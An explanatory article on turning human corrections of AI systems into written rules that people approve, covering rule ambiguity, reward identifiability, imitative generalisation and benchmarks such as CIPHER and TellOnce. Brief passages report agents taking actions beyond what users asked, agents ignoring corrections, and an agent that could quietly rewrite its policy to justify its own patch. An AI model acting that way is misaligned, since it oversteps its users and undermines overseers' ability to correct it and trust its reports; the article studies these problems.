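# Turning human corrections into explicit rules that people must approve

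## How corrections become rules that people approve

A person corrects an AI system when they change or reject its output. For example, an editor might rewrite a draft, a clinician might strike out a value that a model took from a trial report, or a user might pick the second of two answers. Most of these are implicit corrections, which show what the person wanted but not why. Several methods try to put the reason into words. They infer a general rule that would explain a batch of corrections (rule induction), then show it to a person, who must approve it before the system applies it.

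A rule inferred from corrections is a candidate rule until a person ratifies it, which means deciding that it may govern future behaviour. The reviewer, who approves, amends or rejects the rule, need not be the person who made the corrections. For example, a team leader may have to ratify rules inferred from the edits of a dozen staff, and so judge other people's reasons. The process works only as well as the reviewer can tell right rules from wrong ones.

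### Forty refunds

Suppose a shop lets an AI assistant decide refund requests, and a manager looks over its decisions. Of 40 decisions the manager overrides 8. All 8 refunds were above £200, and all 8 came from accounts under 30 days old. None of the other 32 had either feature. The manager gives no reasons. Four candidate rules suggest themselves:

- A: send to a person any refund above £200.
- B: send to a person any refund from an account under 30 days old.
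- C: send to a person any refund that is above £200 and comes from such an account.
- D: send to a person any refund that is above £200 or comes from such an account.

Each rule matches all 8 overrides and none of the other 32 decisions, so the record gives no reason to choose one over another. The manager's actual reason was B.

A, C and D are therefore misgeneralized rules, meaning that they fit the observed corrections but give unwanted results in new cases. For example, the manager would want to review a £60 refund to a week-old account, but would approve a £450 refund to a customer of six years without a close look. Under A, the assistant gets both wrong by referring only the £450 refund. Under C, it refers neither, so the manager doesn't see the £60 refund. Under D, it refers both, so a good customer waits unnecessarily.

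The size of the refunds is a spurious pattern here, meaning a feature that accompanied the corrections but was not the reason for them. A refund rule could reasonably mention size, so a reviewer who expects spurious patterns to look out of place will miss this one.

Even B needs a scope, which defines the people, tasks and conditions it applies to, and any exceptions. The 40 decisions don't settle whether B covers exchanges and store credit, whether it binds the manager of another branch, or how it applies to an old customer who opened a second account last week. A rule based on the right reason can still do harm if its scope is wrong.

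### The six steps

Turning corrections into a working rule takes six steps: recording the corrections, proposing rules, testing them on held-out cases, getting people's approval, applying the approved rules, and revising them.

The log has to include the 32 decisions that the manager left alone, because without them it would contain no evidence against a rule that refers every refund. It also needs the relevant features. If it omits the age of the account, no method can propose B. Edits are convenient to use because people already make them in their ordinary work. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that infers a written description of a user's preferences from past edits to summaries and emails, without asking the user any further questions. Nanonets, whose agents process invoices and other business documents,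 also asks the user for a short note on why they corrected a value.

In recent systems, a language model drafts the candidate rules. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner for coding agents that extracts the requested behaviour and its scope, conditions and exceptions from a user's complaint. The learner does not store instructions that apply only to the current task, and it keeps a rule inactive while the meaning is unclear. Someone must also decide whether a correction should become a rule. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) leaves that decision to the engineer who received the review comment, who considers whether the mistake would plausibly recur in a different context.

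A held-out case is one that the method did not see while drafting the rule. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system tested on such cases. The system answers questions about a table of 159 cancer trial records, including some about attributes that the table does not store, such as the class of a drug. From corrections on 299 questions, the system wrote and validated 24 short programs, each in effect a rule for deriving an attribute. On 1,201 held-out questions, its F1 score, which falls when a system misses right values or returns wrong ones, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. To check whether the system had just memorised answers, the team then drew corrections from only half of the trials. On the other half, it got 90.5% of values right, compared with 84.1%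 before any feedback.

On one family of 17 questions about anti-VEGF agents, a type of cancer drug, F1 fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system wrongly applied a rule it had learned for a neighbouring family. Anyone who looked only at the average, which rose seven points, would have missed this failure. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that experts must approve learned rules with the validation record in view. That seems right, but they simulated the corrections from reference answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a clinician would have caught the bad rule.

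Another weakness of held-out tests is that they expose a misgeneralized rule only if the held-out cases include some that the rule gets wrong. If someone sets aside ten of the manager's 40 refund decisions before drafting anything, A, B, C and D will all score perfectly on those ten.

On the Nanonets platform, every rule begins as a draft, even one that the user typed in directly, and the agent does not use it until someone approves it. A manager who approves B also has to decide how strictly the assistant should apply it. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) elicits investment preferences through conversation, without corrections, but its distinction between hard and soft rules is useful here too. A hard rule disqualifies any portfolio that breaks it, while a soft rule only counts against the portfolio.

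An approved rule needs an executor, the model or procedure that turns a list of principles into a decision on a case. For a rule as precise as B, a few lines of code are enough. For a rule about tone or fairness, the executor is usually a language model that has the rule in its prompt and must interpret it. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) splits the work further among a model that proposes principles, a model that turns each principle into a vote on each case, and a procedure that combines the votes. A reviewer's approval of a principle's wording does not cover how the voting model interprets it.

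Finally, rules need revising over time. Nanonets tells its customers to review theirs when approval limits change, when a vendor redesigns its documents, or when the agent starts applying an old rule in the wrong place. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, engineers reword a rule that proves too broad or too narrow, and colleagues review the change before it enters the shared file. *RuleChef* (2026), a system for extracting and classifying text, instructs a language model to merge near-duplicates, remove rules that hurt more than they help, and narrow over-broad patterns. Such edits deserve some suspicion, because merging two rules creates a new candidate rule with a new scope, which the earlier approvals do not cover.

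### Approving an output, approving a rule, checking obedience

A manager who clicks "approve" may be approving an output, approving a rule, or confirming that the assistant follows a rule. Approving an output decides one refund, while approving a rule decides an open-ended class of refunds, most of which the manager has never seen. To confirm that the assistant follows a rule, the manager checks whether it sends new-account refunds to a person, without reviewing the rule itself.

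*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (Castle and Rubeck, 2026) builds a workflow for coding agents around these distinctions. When an output looks wrong, a reviewer first compares it with the current written policy. If the policy already covers the case, the program is at fault and the policy stays unchanged. If the policy is incomplete or mistaken, an operator must approve both the corrected output and "the minimum general rule the case authorizes". Without that separation, an agent could quietly rewrite the policy to justify its own patch. In the paper's single demonstration run, with one model, 8 of 14 test cases led to a policy change. The run illustrates the procedure but doesn't show that it beats the alternatives. Preferring minimal rules is also not always safe. An operator who had only the refund record would pick C, the narrowest of the four, and the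 manager would still have to catch every small refund to a new account by hand.

People also behave differently when they approve rules and when they approve actions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action individually. Others first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. The rule-setters blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in their group. The two designs differed in several ways, so the gap does not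 show that rules themselves weaken protection. But all four refund rules are "ask" rules too. Ratifying B only sends each new-account refund back to a person, who reviews it like any other output.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well six models obeyed corrections, using 29 checks drawn from real cases in which coding agents had gone against a user's correction. The models satisfied 31.6% of the checks with no rules, 55.0% when given the full list of rules, and 70.1% when the rules had an explicit scope and a checker tested the agent's behaviour against them during the task. These cases were hard by design, but even with the checker, a reviewer could approve the right rule and still see the agent break it about three times in ten.

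### Origins

Psychologists derived formulas from people's decisions long before anyone did it for AI systems. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, fitted weighted sums to the judgments of individual assessors, but warned that different formulas can predict the same judgments equally well, so even perfect prediction does not reveal how the assessor thinks. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, did the same for 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 patients as more or less psychotic from their test profiles. The typical formula tracked the actual diagnoses slightly better than the psychologist it imitated (correlations of .31 and .28), which Goldberg attributed to the formula's consistency, since people tire and get distracted. In the 1970s, the builders of expert systems, programs that reason from explicit rules, wanted to get those rules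 from experts, and Davis's *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* presented a program that guided an expert through a dialogue to add new ones. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which took shape around 2000, uses observed behaviour to infer a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes or actions and that a system tries to maximize. Written rules became central again with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which used them to train a language model.

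Bai and colleagues' method starts from a constitution, a list of written principles used to judge or train a model. In the first stage, the model answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful, criticises its answer against one principle, and rewrites it. After several rounds, the researchers train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Those choices are used to train a preference model, whose scores guide further training. The constitution had about ten principles, which Bai and colleagues admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. In this method, people write the rules first and then train the model to follow them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse the process in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They start from preference comparisons, which record which of two outputs a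 person preferred, and look for a short constitution from which a language model can reproduce those choices.

### What a written rule gives and what it costs

Written rules have several advantages over training a model directly on the corrections. Bai and colleagues point out that the usual training on human preferences requires tens of thousands of labels, and nobody can grasp what so many labels add up to, whereas anyone can read ten sentences. Readers can also change the rules, and Gao and colleagues count it as an advantage that users can view and modify what the system has inferred about them without retraining. People other than the author can also object to specific parts of a written rule, which they can't do with a set of model weights. A colleague who reads rule B can object that it treats every new customer as a suspect, or ask why 30 days and not 14.

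Rules also have well-known drawbacks. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that the AI company Anthropic uses to shape its model Claude, says that clear rules are predictable and make violations easy to identify, but that they often fail to anticipate a situation and do damage when followed rigidly. It adds that a model taught always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even where that does not serve the person, might learn more broadly to protect itself first. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* accordingly describes a move from a list of standalone principles to explained values, with fixed rules kept for a few high-stakes behaviours.

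Summarizing corrections as rules also loses information. Findeis and colleagues call a constitution a "lossy" compression of the preferences behind it. They accept that a reward model trained on extensive data might predict those preferences better, though in their tests, with little data, a fine-tuned reward model did worse than the constitution. A manager may react to the wording of a request, or make a graded trade-off between the sum and the customer's history, and a one-line rule records neither. Numerical models can lose information too. Tiwari and colleagues keep explicit rules alongside their numerical model of a user's preferences because simple weights cannot express some conditional preferences.

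Direct training also has the problem of the four refund rules. A model trained on the manager's 40 decisions must still handle a £60 refund to a week-old account. It will in effect follow A, B, C, D or some blend of them, but the manager will have no written rule to read and reject.

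## Theory: why the same corrections fit many rules

### Bayes' rule on the forty refunds

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a candidate rule in the light of evidence. It multiplies the rule's prior (how probable someone thought it beforehand) by its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the rule were right), then divides by the sum of those products over all the candidates:

P(rule | log) = P(rule) × P(log | rule) / Σ P(r) × P(log | r)

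Suppose someone who hasn't seen the refund log assigns prior probabilities of 0.4 to A (refunds above £200), 0.3 to B (accounts under 30 days old), 0.2 to C (both features) and 0.1 to D (either feature). If the manager never makes a mistake, the 40 decisions have a likelihood of 1 under each rule, so every posterior equals its prior. A is still the most probable rule after the person sees the log, although the manager's reason was B.

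Slips don't change this. If the manager gets 5% of decisions wrong at random, each rule gives the log a likelihood of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13, and that factor cancels. A longer log doesn't help either, as long as large refunds and new accounts keep turning up together. (The calculation assumes that the rules describe only how the manager decides a request, and have no bearing on which requests come in.)

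Suppose the manager now overrides a £60 refund to a week-old account. That decision has a probability of 0.95 under B and D, and 0.05 under A and C. The probability of B rises from 0.30 to 0.70, that of D rises to 0.23, and that of A drops from 0.40 to 0.05. If the manager then lets through a £450 refund to a customer of six years, the probability of B reaches 0.95. Both requests are discriminating cases, meaning examples on which two candidate rules lead to different decisions. Together they single out B, which 40 ordinary decisions could not do. A system could also invent such a case and ask the manager about it.

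A judgment of plausibility can also decide between the rules. A manager who reads the four rules and remembers worrying about new accounts might give B a probability of 0.9, and the evidence in the log would not change it. The added confidence comes entirely from the manager's memory, so if that memory is wrong, nothing in the log will correct the error.

Many other rules would fit the log besides these four candidates. A threshold of £201 might fit as well as £200, and so would a rule that lists the eight order numbers and refers only those orders. Any method that produces a single rule must therefore rank some rules above others that fit equally well, whether or not its designers state that preference.

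### Preferring the shorter rule

Minimum description length is one such preference. Write the rule down in a fixed language, add a list of the cases it gets wrong, and choose the rule with the smallest total in bits:

total length = L(rule) + L(exceptions, given the rule)

Without a rule, recording which 8 of the 40 decisions the manager overrode takes about 26 bits, because there are nearly 77 million ways to pick 8 from 40. If a feature with its threshold takes 10 bits, and an "and" or "or" takes 1, then A and B take 10 bits each and C and D take 21 each. None of the four has exceptions. The method discards the list of eight order numbers because it saves no bits, and ranks A and B equally, above C and D. If the manager had let through one large refund to an old customer, A would have needed about 5 more bits to list that case as an exception, and B would have ranked above it, with 10 bits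 against 15.

Measuring rules by description length amounts to giving a rule of length L bits a prior probability proportional to 2 to the power of −L, so each extra bit halves it. With the lengths above, A starts out 2,048 times as probable as C. This strong preference comes entirely from a convention for counting bits, before anyone has asked the manager.

Which rule is shorter depends on the convention. If the shop's database stores each account's age, A and B are equally short. If it stores only the date the account opened, B needs a subtraction, so A is shorter. If it already has a "new customer" flag, B is shorter. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) states the general point: the length of a shortest description differs between two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. A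 long log usually outweighs the constant because exceptions to a wrong rule accumulate, but the refund log never produces an exception to A.

People's reasons for their corrections can also be complicated. A manager may exempt regular customers, except during the January sales, for reasons that made sense years ago. A short rule that fits the log will miss such exceptions unless the log happens to contain examples of them.

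Brevity does have practical merits. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose rules from the failures of AI agents that use software tools, then applies a description-length objective to consolidate them into fewer, more general rules. These rules improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar tools. But a tool call either succeeds or fails, so a bad rule can be detected quickly, whereas there is no comparable test for a manager's reason.

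### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem, with numbers in place of sentences. Suppose the assistant scores each request by adding one weight if the refund is large and another if the account is new, then subtracting 1 for the trouble of a referral. It refers the request when the score is positive. Any two weights that add up to more than 1 fit the 40 decisions. Weights of 2 for a large refund and 0 for a new account reproduce A, and swapping them reproduces B. Weights of 0.6 each reproduce C, and weights of 2 each reproduce D.

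Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue for the whole method. Their main theorem covers a finite set of situations, or states, with known probabilities of moving between them, and a person who always takes the best action. Call that action a₁ in every state. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) sets out the theorem, a list of rewards R explains the behaviour if and only if, for every other action a,

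(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_a is the table of probabilities that action a leads from one state to another, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The part (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to someone who keeps taking a₁. The condition therefore requires that switching to another action never leads, on average, to states of higher value. If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds, so zero reward is consistent with whatever the person did.

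To choose among the remaining rewards, Ng and Russell prefer those that put the observed action furthest ahead of the next best, and they penalize large rewards, which leaves most states with a reward of zero. These are sensible ways to break ties and keep the problem solvable by standard linear programming, but they add no information about the person. In the refund example, a penalty on the sum of the two weights is the same for "2 for size, 0 for age" and "0 for size, 2 for age".

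Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards cannot be distinguished using various kinds of data. They assume unlimited data and a person who behaves exactly as the learning algorithm supposes. If the person always acts optimally, the data fit every reward that has the same best actions. If the person errs at random, but less often when more is at stake, the data narrow down the reward further, because the frequency of errors shows how much better one option is than another. Even then, two kinds of change to the reward do not affect the person's behaviour.

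The better known of them is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving. If Φ(s) is the bonus for state s, the new reward for moving from s to s′ is the old reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole course of action, the bonuses cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting state, so no choice changes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the corresponding theorem to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, with a later version in 2021, and adds that richer data make no difference. Someone reviewing an inferred reward could therefore be reassured or alarmed by a point for opening the customer's file, even though it has no effect on any decision.

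Behaviour also reveals only the average value of an action's possible results. Suppose nine in ten referrals at a shop end in a quick check and one in ten ends in a complaint. A referral is worth 0.8 on average whether the rewards are 1 for a check and −1 for a complaint, or 2 for a check and −10 for a complaint. The manager's behaviour at this shop therefore can't distinguish between the two pairs of rewards. At a branch where half of all referrals end in complaints, however, a referral is worth 0 on average under the first pair and −4 under the second.

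Skalse and colleagues formalize this as a theorem about transfer. If an action has different consequences in a new setting, rewards that fit the old data perfectly can give that action any value. The theorem requires that rewards can depend on what happens after an action, as complaints do here. They note that the ambiguity is mostly harmless within a single unchanging setting, since any reward with the right best actions will do. It matters for written rules because people write them partly to use in other settings.

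Preference comparisons can reveal more about a person's reward than observed behaviour can. If a person compares any two stretches of behaviour, however short, and errs in the same graded way, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen. Somebody who compares a complaint directly with a quick check reveals how bad the complaint is. A person who never errs reveals less, because their comparisons give only a ranking. For example, knowing that someone prefers a full refund to a partial one, and a partial one to none, does not determine whether they would take a sure partial refund over a coin toss between a full refund and none.

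Managers and editors mostly give a narrower kind of correction, in which they improve on what the system just did. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited corrections of this kind rule out fewer rewards than unlimited free comparisons do. A free comparison can rank any two courses of action, while a correction can compare two only if they start from the same point. The proof assumes that the person never makes a mistake and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, like the refund score above.

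On the same assumptions, Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback of every kind from one setting can still leave the reward undetermined, depending on which combinations of features the setting can produce. The refund log fixes a lower limit for the sum of the two weights, but no request in it tests one weight against the other, so more feedback on similar requests adds nothing. Feedback from a branch where long-standing customers ask for large refunds would add information.

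Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that behaviour in sufficiently different settings or under two different discount rates can resolve the ambiguity. Their result applies to people whose choices are partly random in a particular way. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same kind of randomness and excludes perfectly consistent experts, because the randomness makes the reward recoverable. The method still works if a person is more or less random than assumed, since that only rescales the reward, but systematic mistakes are harder to deal with.

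### Telling wants from mistakes

Suppose the manager lets a £60 refund to a week-old account go through. This fits C, which doesn't call for a review, but it also fits B if the manager meant to review the refund and missed it, perhaps because small sums are easy to overlook. A manager who follows B but overlooks every small refund makes the same decisions as a careful manager who follows C. Earlier, the discriminating cases identified the manager's rule only because the calculation assumed that slips were rare and random.

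*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) states that a learner needs a correct model of the person to find the right reward, and that earlier attempts to model people's errors treated their behaviour as fixed over time. But a manager who hears about a new-account scam halfway through the log may decide the last 20 refunds differently from the first 20.

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a learner can infer about a person's wants if it assumes nothing about how people err. They model the person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They give the learner perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour and surroundings, so further observation cannot help. Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner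 that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. An assistant that tries to serve the person without further assumptions therefore cannot rule out a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

Results like this usually disappear once the learner prefers simple explanations, so the rest of the paper tests that remedy. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three absurd explanations that are nearly as simple as any explanation can be:

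- The person wants nothing, and behaves this way anyway.
- The person is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what they do at every moment.
- The person is perfectly irrational, always choosing the worst option, and wants the opposite of what they do.

If a planner and a reward together explain the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward generates it, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines of code to a program that produces the behaviour, so its complexity is within a small constant of the minimum. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the true pair describes a person who wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it. This reversed pair predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple as the true pair.

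The argument works only if operations such as "reverse the sign" are short in the chosen programming language, as they are in any ordinary one. The sensible explanation must also be appreciably more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, citing the variety of human biases and the way judgments of rationality differ between cultures and even within one person. The claim about reversed wants does not depend on this conjecture.

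This ambiguity is a bigger problem for an assistant than for a physicist who only wants predictions. Physicists also split a record of events into laws and starting conditions, and trivial splits are possible there too, but a physicist who only wants predictions can use any of several splits that predict the same events. An assistant has to act on what the manager wants without repeating their oversights, so it has to separate the two correctly.

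Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They add that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, and that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what somebody else was trying to do. A reviewer who says of the £60 refund "that one slipped through" supplies such an assumption by treating the refund as a mistake.

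### What approval of a rule could add

Collecting more approved outputs does not show which rule is correct. *An accepted edit verifies the change, not the rule*, a note on learning from edits, points out that a person who accepts an edit has judged one wording in one context, without considering the general rule a learner might draw from it. An edit that restructures a passage may also clear up an undefined term, so its acceptance does not show whether to credit a rule about structure or one about defining terms. The rule may also pick up one author's habits, or the text may follow the rule and get worse in some other way.

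According to the note, accepted edits are still the best available starting point. It recommends that a rule gain its status through repeated independent confirmation, and that the system be able to withdraw it. This advice is sound if the confirmations include cases where the candidate rules give different results. Eight more approved referrals of large refunds to new accounts would confirm A, B, C and D equally.

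Ratification provides another kind of evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Suppose rule B has a prior probability of 0.3 of being right, and the reviewer approves 90% of right rules. If they also approve 10% of wrong rules, their approval raises B's probability to 0.79. If they approve 60% of wrong rules, it rises only to 0.39. If they approve right and wrong rules equally often, it stays at 0.3.

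In 2020, Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious use of human judgment, called "Learning the Prior". *Imitative Generalisation* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version with an example about dogs. In a set of labelled photographs, every husky stands on snow. In a second, unlabelled set, some huskies stand on grass. A neural network may learn to label a picture a husky when its lower half is white, which works perfectly on the labelled set. A person who has never heard of huskies would still think the word probably refers to the fluffy, wolf-like animal.

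The method brings that human sense of what is likely into the search. Let z be a text that explains how to label the pictures, x a picture and y its label. The method looks for the z that maximizes

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z)

The first term is the log probability a person assigns to z before seeing any data. The second is the sum, over the labelled examples, of the log probability a person would assign to the actual label if they took z as true. People cannot score millions of candidate texts, so they answer a sample of these questions, usually by comparing two options, and models learn to imitate their answers. As the search moves to new candidates, the developers collect new judgments and retrain the models. People then use the winning text to label some of the new pictures, and a final model learns from those labels how to label the rest.

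In the refund example, z is a candidate rule. Suppose that by coincidence all eight overridden refunds also came in on a Tuesday, and none of the other 32 did. Suppose too that the person making the judgments thinks B fairly likely, and allows for slips on 5% of decisions. Under a vague rule such as "refer anything suspicious", they can do no better than give each actual decision a probability of 0.7. Some possible scores, in natural logs, are:

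| Candidate z | Prior | Log prior | Log likelihood of 40 decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: account under 30 days old | 0.6 | −0.51 | −2.05 | −2.56 |
| A: refund above £200 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −2.05 | −3.66 |
| Request came in on a Tuesday | 0.0001 | −9.21 | −2.05 | −11.26 |
| Refer anything suspicious | 0.1 | −2.30 | −14.27 | −16.57 |

The Tuesday rule fits the log as well as B does, but it ranks below B because the person finds it absurd. The vague rule also ranks below B, even though it sounds reasonable, because nobody could predict the manager's decisions from it. Enough wrong predictions can outweigh a strong prior. Each decision that B got wrong would lower its score by 2.94, and after three such misses it would fall just below the Tuesday rule.

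The method also repeats the person's mistakes. With the original priors of 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, A scores −2.97 and B scores −3.26, so the method picks A. People reject spurious patterns they find silly, such as those involving snow or Tuesdays, but not one based on the size of a refund.

### Objections to relying on a readable explanation

Barnes describes imitative generalisation as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and the later *Notes on Learning the Prior* presents it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan. The difficulties mostly concern z, and also apply to more modest schemes in which a person approves written rules.

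The explanation may be too long to read, because a text that held everything an image model knows about pictures would be enormous. Barnes hopes people could consult it with help from other AI systems, for example by having two systems debate what the text implies for a given case. A reviewer can easily read four refund rules but would have the same problem with several hundred. Reading them one at a time is not enough, because two rules that look harmless separately can conflict or produce bad results together.

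People may also find a false explanation plausible, and a search makes this worse by selecting whatever scores highest with them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the parallel problem in systems trained on human preferences. It treats the learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability q and a spurious feature s:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

It then gives an example in which optimizing the reward lowers true acceptance, even though the reward looked predictive in training. The same arithmetic would apply to plausibility scores. Let q be how correct a rule is and s how well it reads, with α set to 0.5. A clumsy rule with q at 0.8 and s at 0.1 scores 0.45, while a polished one with q at 0.6 and s at 0.9 scores 0.75. The more candidates a system tries before showing one to a reviewer, the more likely it is to find one that reads well but is wrong.

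Finally, a readable explanation may leave out part of what the model has learned. Barnes notes that teaching somebody to recognise a breed is easier with pictures than with words, and suggests that z could instead be a neural network with written notes on what each part detects. People could then judge whether the network's structure fits its notes. But the notes can be wrong even when the network fits the data. For example, if a part that detects snow were described as a "husky detector", the network would work just as well on the labelled photographs. A person might catch the error by noticing that the part fires without any sign of ears or fur, if the network is simple enough to inspect.

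## Benchmark tests of rules learned from edits and comments

Benchmarks can measure whether rules learned from corrections improve later work. Typically, a system writes rules from a series of corrections and then attempts new tasks, and researchers count how often it repeats the old mistakes. These experiments need hundreds of corrections, so the corrections usually come from a language model or an answer key instead of a person.

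### Describing the preference behind an edit

In 2024, Gao and colleagues set out a framework called PRELUDE for learning from edits to drafts. In each round, a writing assistant produces a draft and the user edits it before using it. The cost of the round is the edit distance Δ, the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft y into the user's version y′. The assistant tries to minimize the total over T rounds:

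Δ(y₁, y′₁) + Δ(y₂, y′₂) + … + Δ(y_T, y′_T)

The CIPHER algorithm keeps a written description of the user's preference for every document it has handled. For a new document, it finds the k most similar earlier ones and has a language model merge their descriptions into one that guides the draft. If the user then changes almost nothing, CIPHER stores the merged description as correct. If the user changes more than a set amount, the model compares the two versions and writes a new description that would explain the edits. CIPHER skips this step for lightly edited drafts because the model, given no changes to explain, would write that the user has no preferences.

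Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 rounds of summaries and 200 rounds of emails. GPT-4 played the user, with a hidden preference for each type of document. For example, summaries of Wikipedia pages were supposed to be brief bullet points, and summaries of news articles were supposed to be playful stories for young children. The assistant was not told the document type. The simulated user checked whether each draft met the hidden preference and edited it only if it didn't.

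| Method | Edit distance, summaries | Edit distance, emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, merging five descriptions | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| Assistant told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by about a third for summaries and two thirds for emails using one of two ways of measuring similarity between documents. The other brought editing for emails down to 8,391. Applying a single description to every document, with no scope, made summaries worse than no learning at all (second row of the table), presumably because a preference for bullet points does harm when the user wants a children's story.

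Gao and colleagues tested the descriptions' accuracy by measuring how often each one was closer to the true preference for its type of document than to the preference for any other type. CIPHER's descriptions passed this test 48% of the time for summaries, compared with 20% for guessing. For emails, the version that needed the least editing had the least accurate descriptions of the four tested, at 36%, compared with 25% for guessing. Results varied a good deal between runs, so that ordering may be due to chance, but a description can evidently save the user work while being wrong about what they want.

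Some of the errors are visible in the descriptions CIPHER learned. The simulated user wanted movie reviews summarized as direct, concise questions and answers. By round 199, CIPHER described this as "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity". "Whimsical" probably came from its descriptions for paper abstracts, where the word also appears. A real user might well have deleted the word, but CIPHER applies its descriptions without approval, and nobody reviewed them in the experiments.

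People took part in two small follow-up tests of the summaries. In the first, seven people recruited through the team's personal network preferred CIPHER's summary, by majority vote, in 11 of 15 pairs to one from a system that looked up similar past edits. In the second, three people edited a mixture of summaries and changed about twice as much in CIPHER's as in those written with the true preference. The researchers told people which preference to apply in both tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well CIPHER would infer a person's own preference. In the main experiment, GPT-4 both made the edits and explained them, which probably made them easier to explain than another editor's would be.

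### From a complaint to an automatic check

People often state the behaviour they want when they complain, whereas the system has to guess it from an edit. TellOnce, the learner for coding agents, turns complaints into rules, then turns the rules into checks that run while the agent works. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) called the first version TRACE in *Getting Better at Working With You*.

When a user gives the agent an instruction, TellOnce first uses a language model to decide whether it contains a lasting requirement, such as keeping comments in this project that explain why a workaround is needed. To test this step, Zhou and colleagues wrote 192 instructions by phrasing 24 recurring requests in eight ways. Some phrasings made the request permanent, some limited it to the current task, and some left unclear when it should apply. TellOnce rejected all 48 temporary instructions, deferred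 all 24 unclear ones, and accepted 113 of the 120 permanent ones. Results depend on the model. With the same prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 deferred only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions.

TellOnce then sets the rule's scope and exceptions. The rule about comments applies only to the named project and only to edits that affect such an explanation, and it allows the agent to reword the comment. Two independent judges agreed that TellOnce had preserved the behaviour, scope and conditions in 105 of the 120 permanent instructions. In the other 15, the system either missed the requirement or may have altered it. These were clear instructions written for a test, so it would probably make more errors with complaints typed in annoyance.

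A new rule may also repeat, refine or contradict an old one. In the first version, a model chose among five actions: adding the complaint as evidence for an existing rule, revising that rule, replacing it, splitting the complaint into several rules, or creating a new one. The later version can also defer or reject a change, and must quote the user to support every change. On 16 real corrections from three users, it chose the right action 15 times, but both the right action and the right existing rule only 13 times. Most errors occurred when several rules were similar and the model could not identify which one the user meant. If the system wrongly replaces a rule, it keeps the old one on file, but in the first version someone had to notice the mistake and restore the rule by hand.

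Finally, TellOnce tries to turn the rule into a check, which may run before an action, after the agent produces a file, or before it delivers its answer. Suppose the agent edits code that retries a request once, and a comment explains that the retry is there because an old proxy server drops idle connections. The edit fails the check if the agent keeps the retry but deletes the explanation, and passes if the agent shortens the comment but keeps the reason. If the record doesn't contain the original comment, the checker returns "unknown", which does not block the work.

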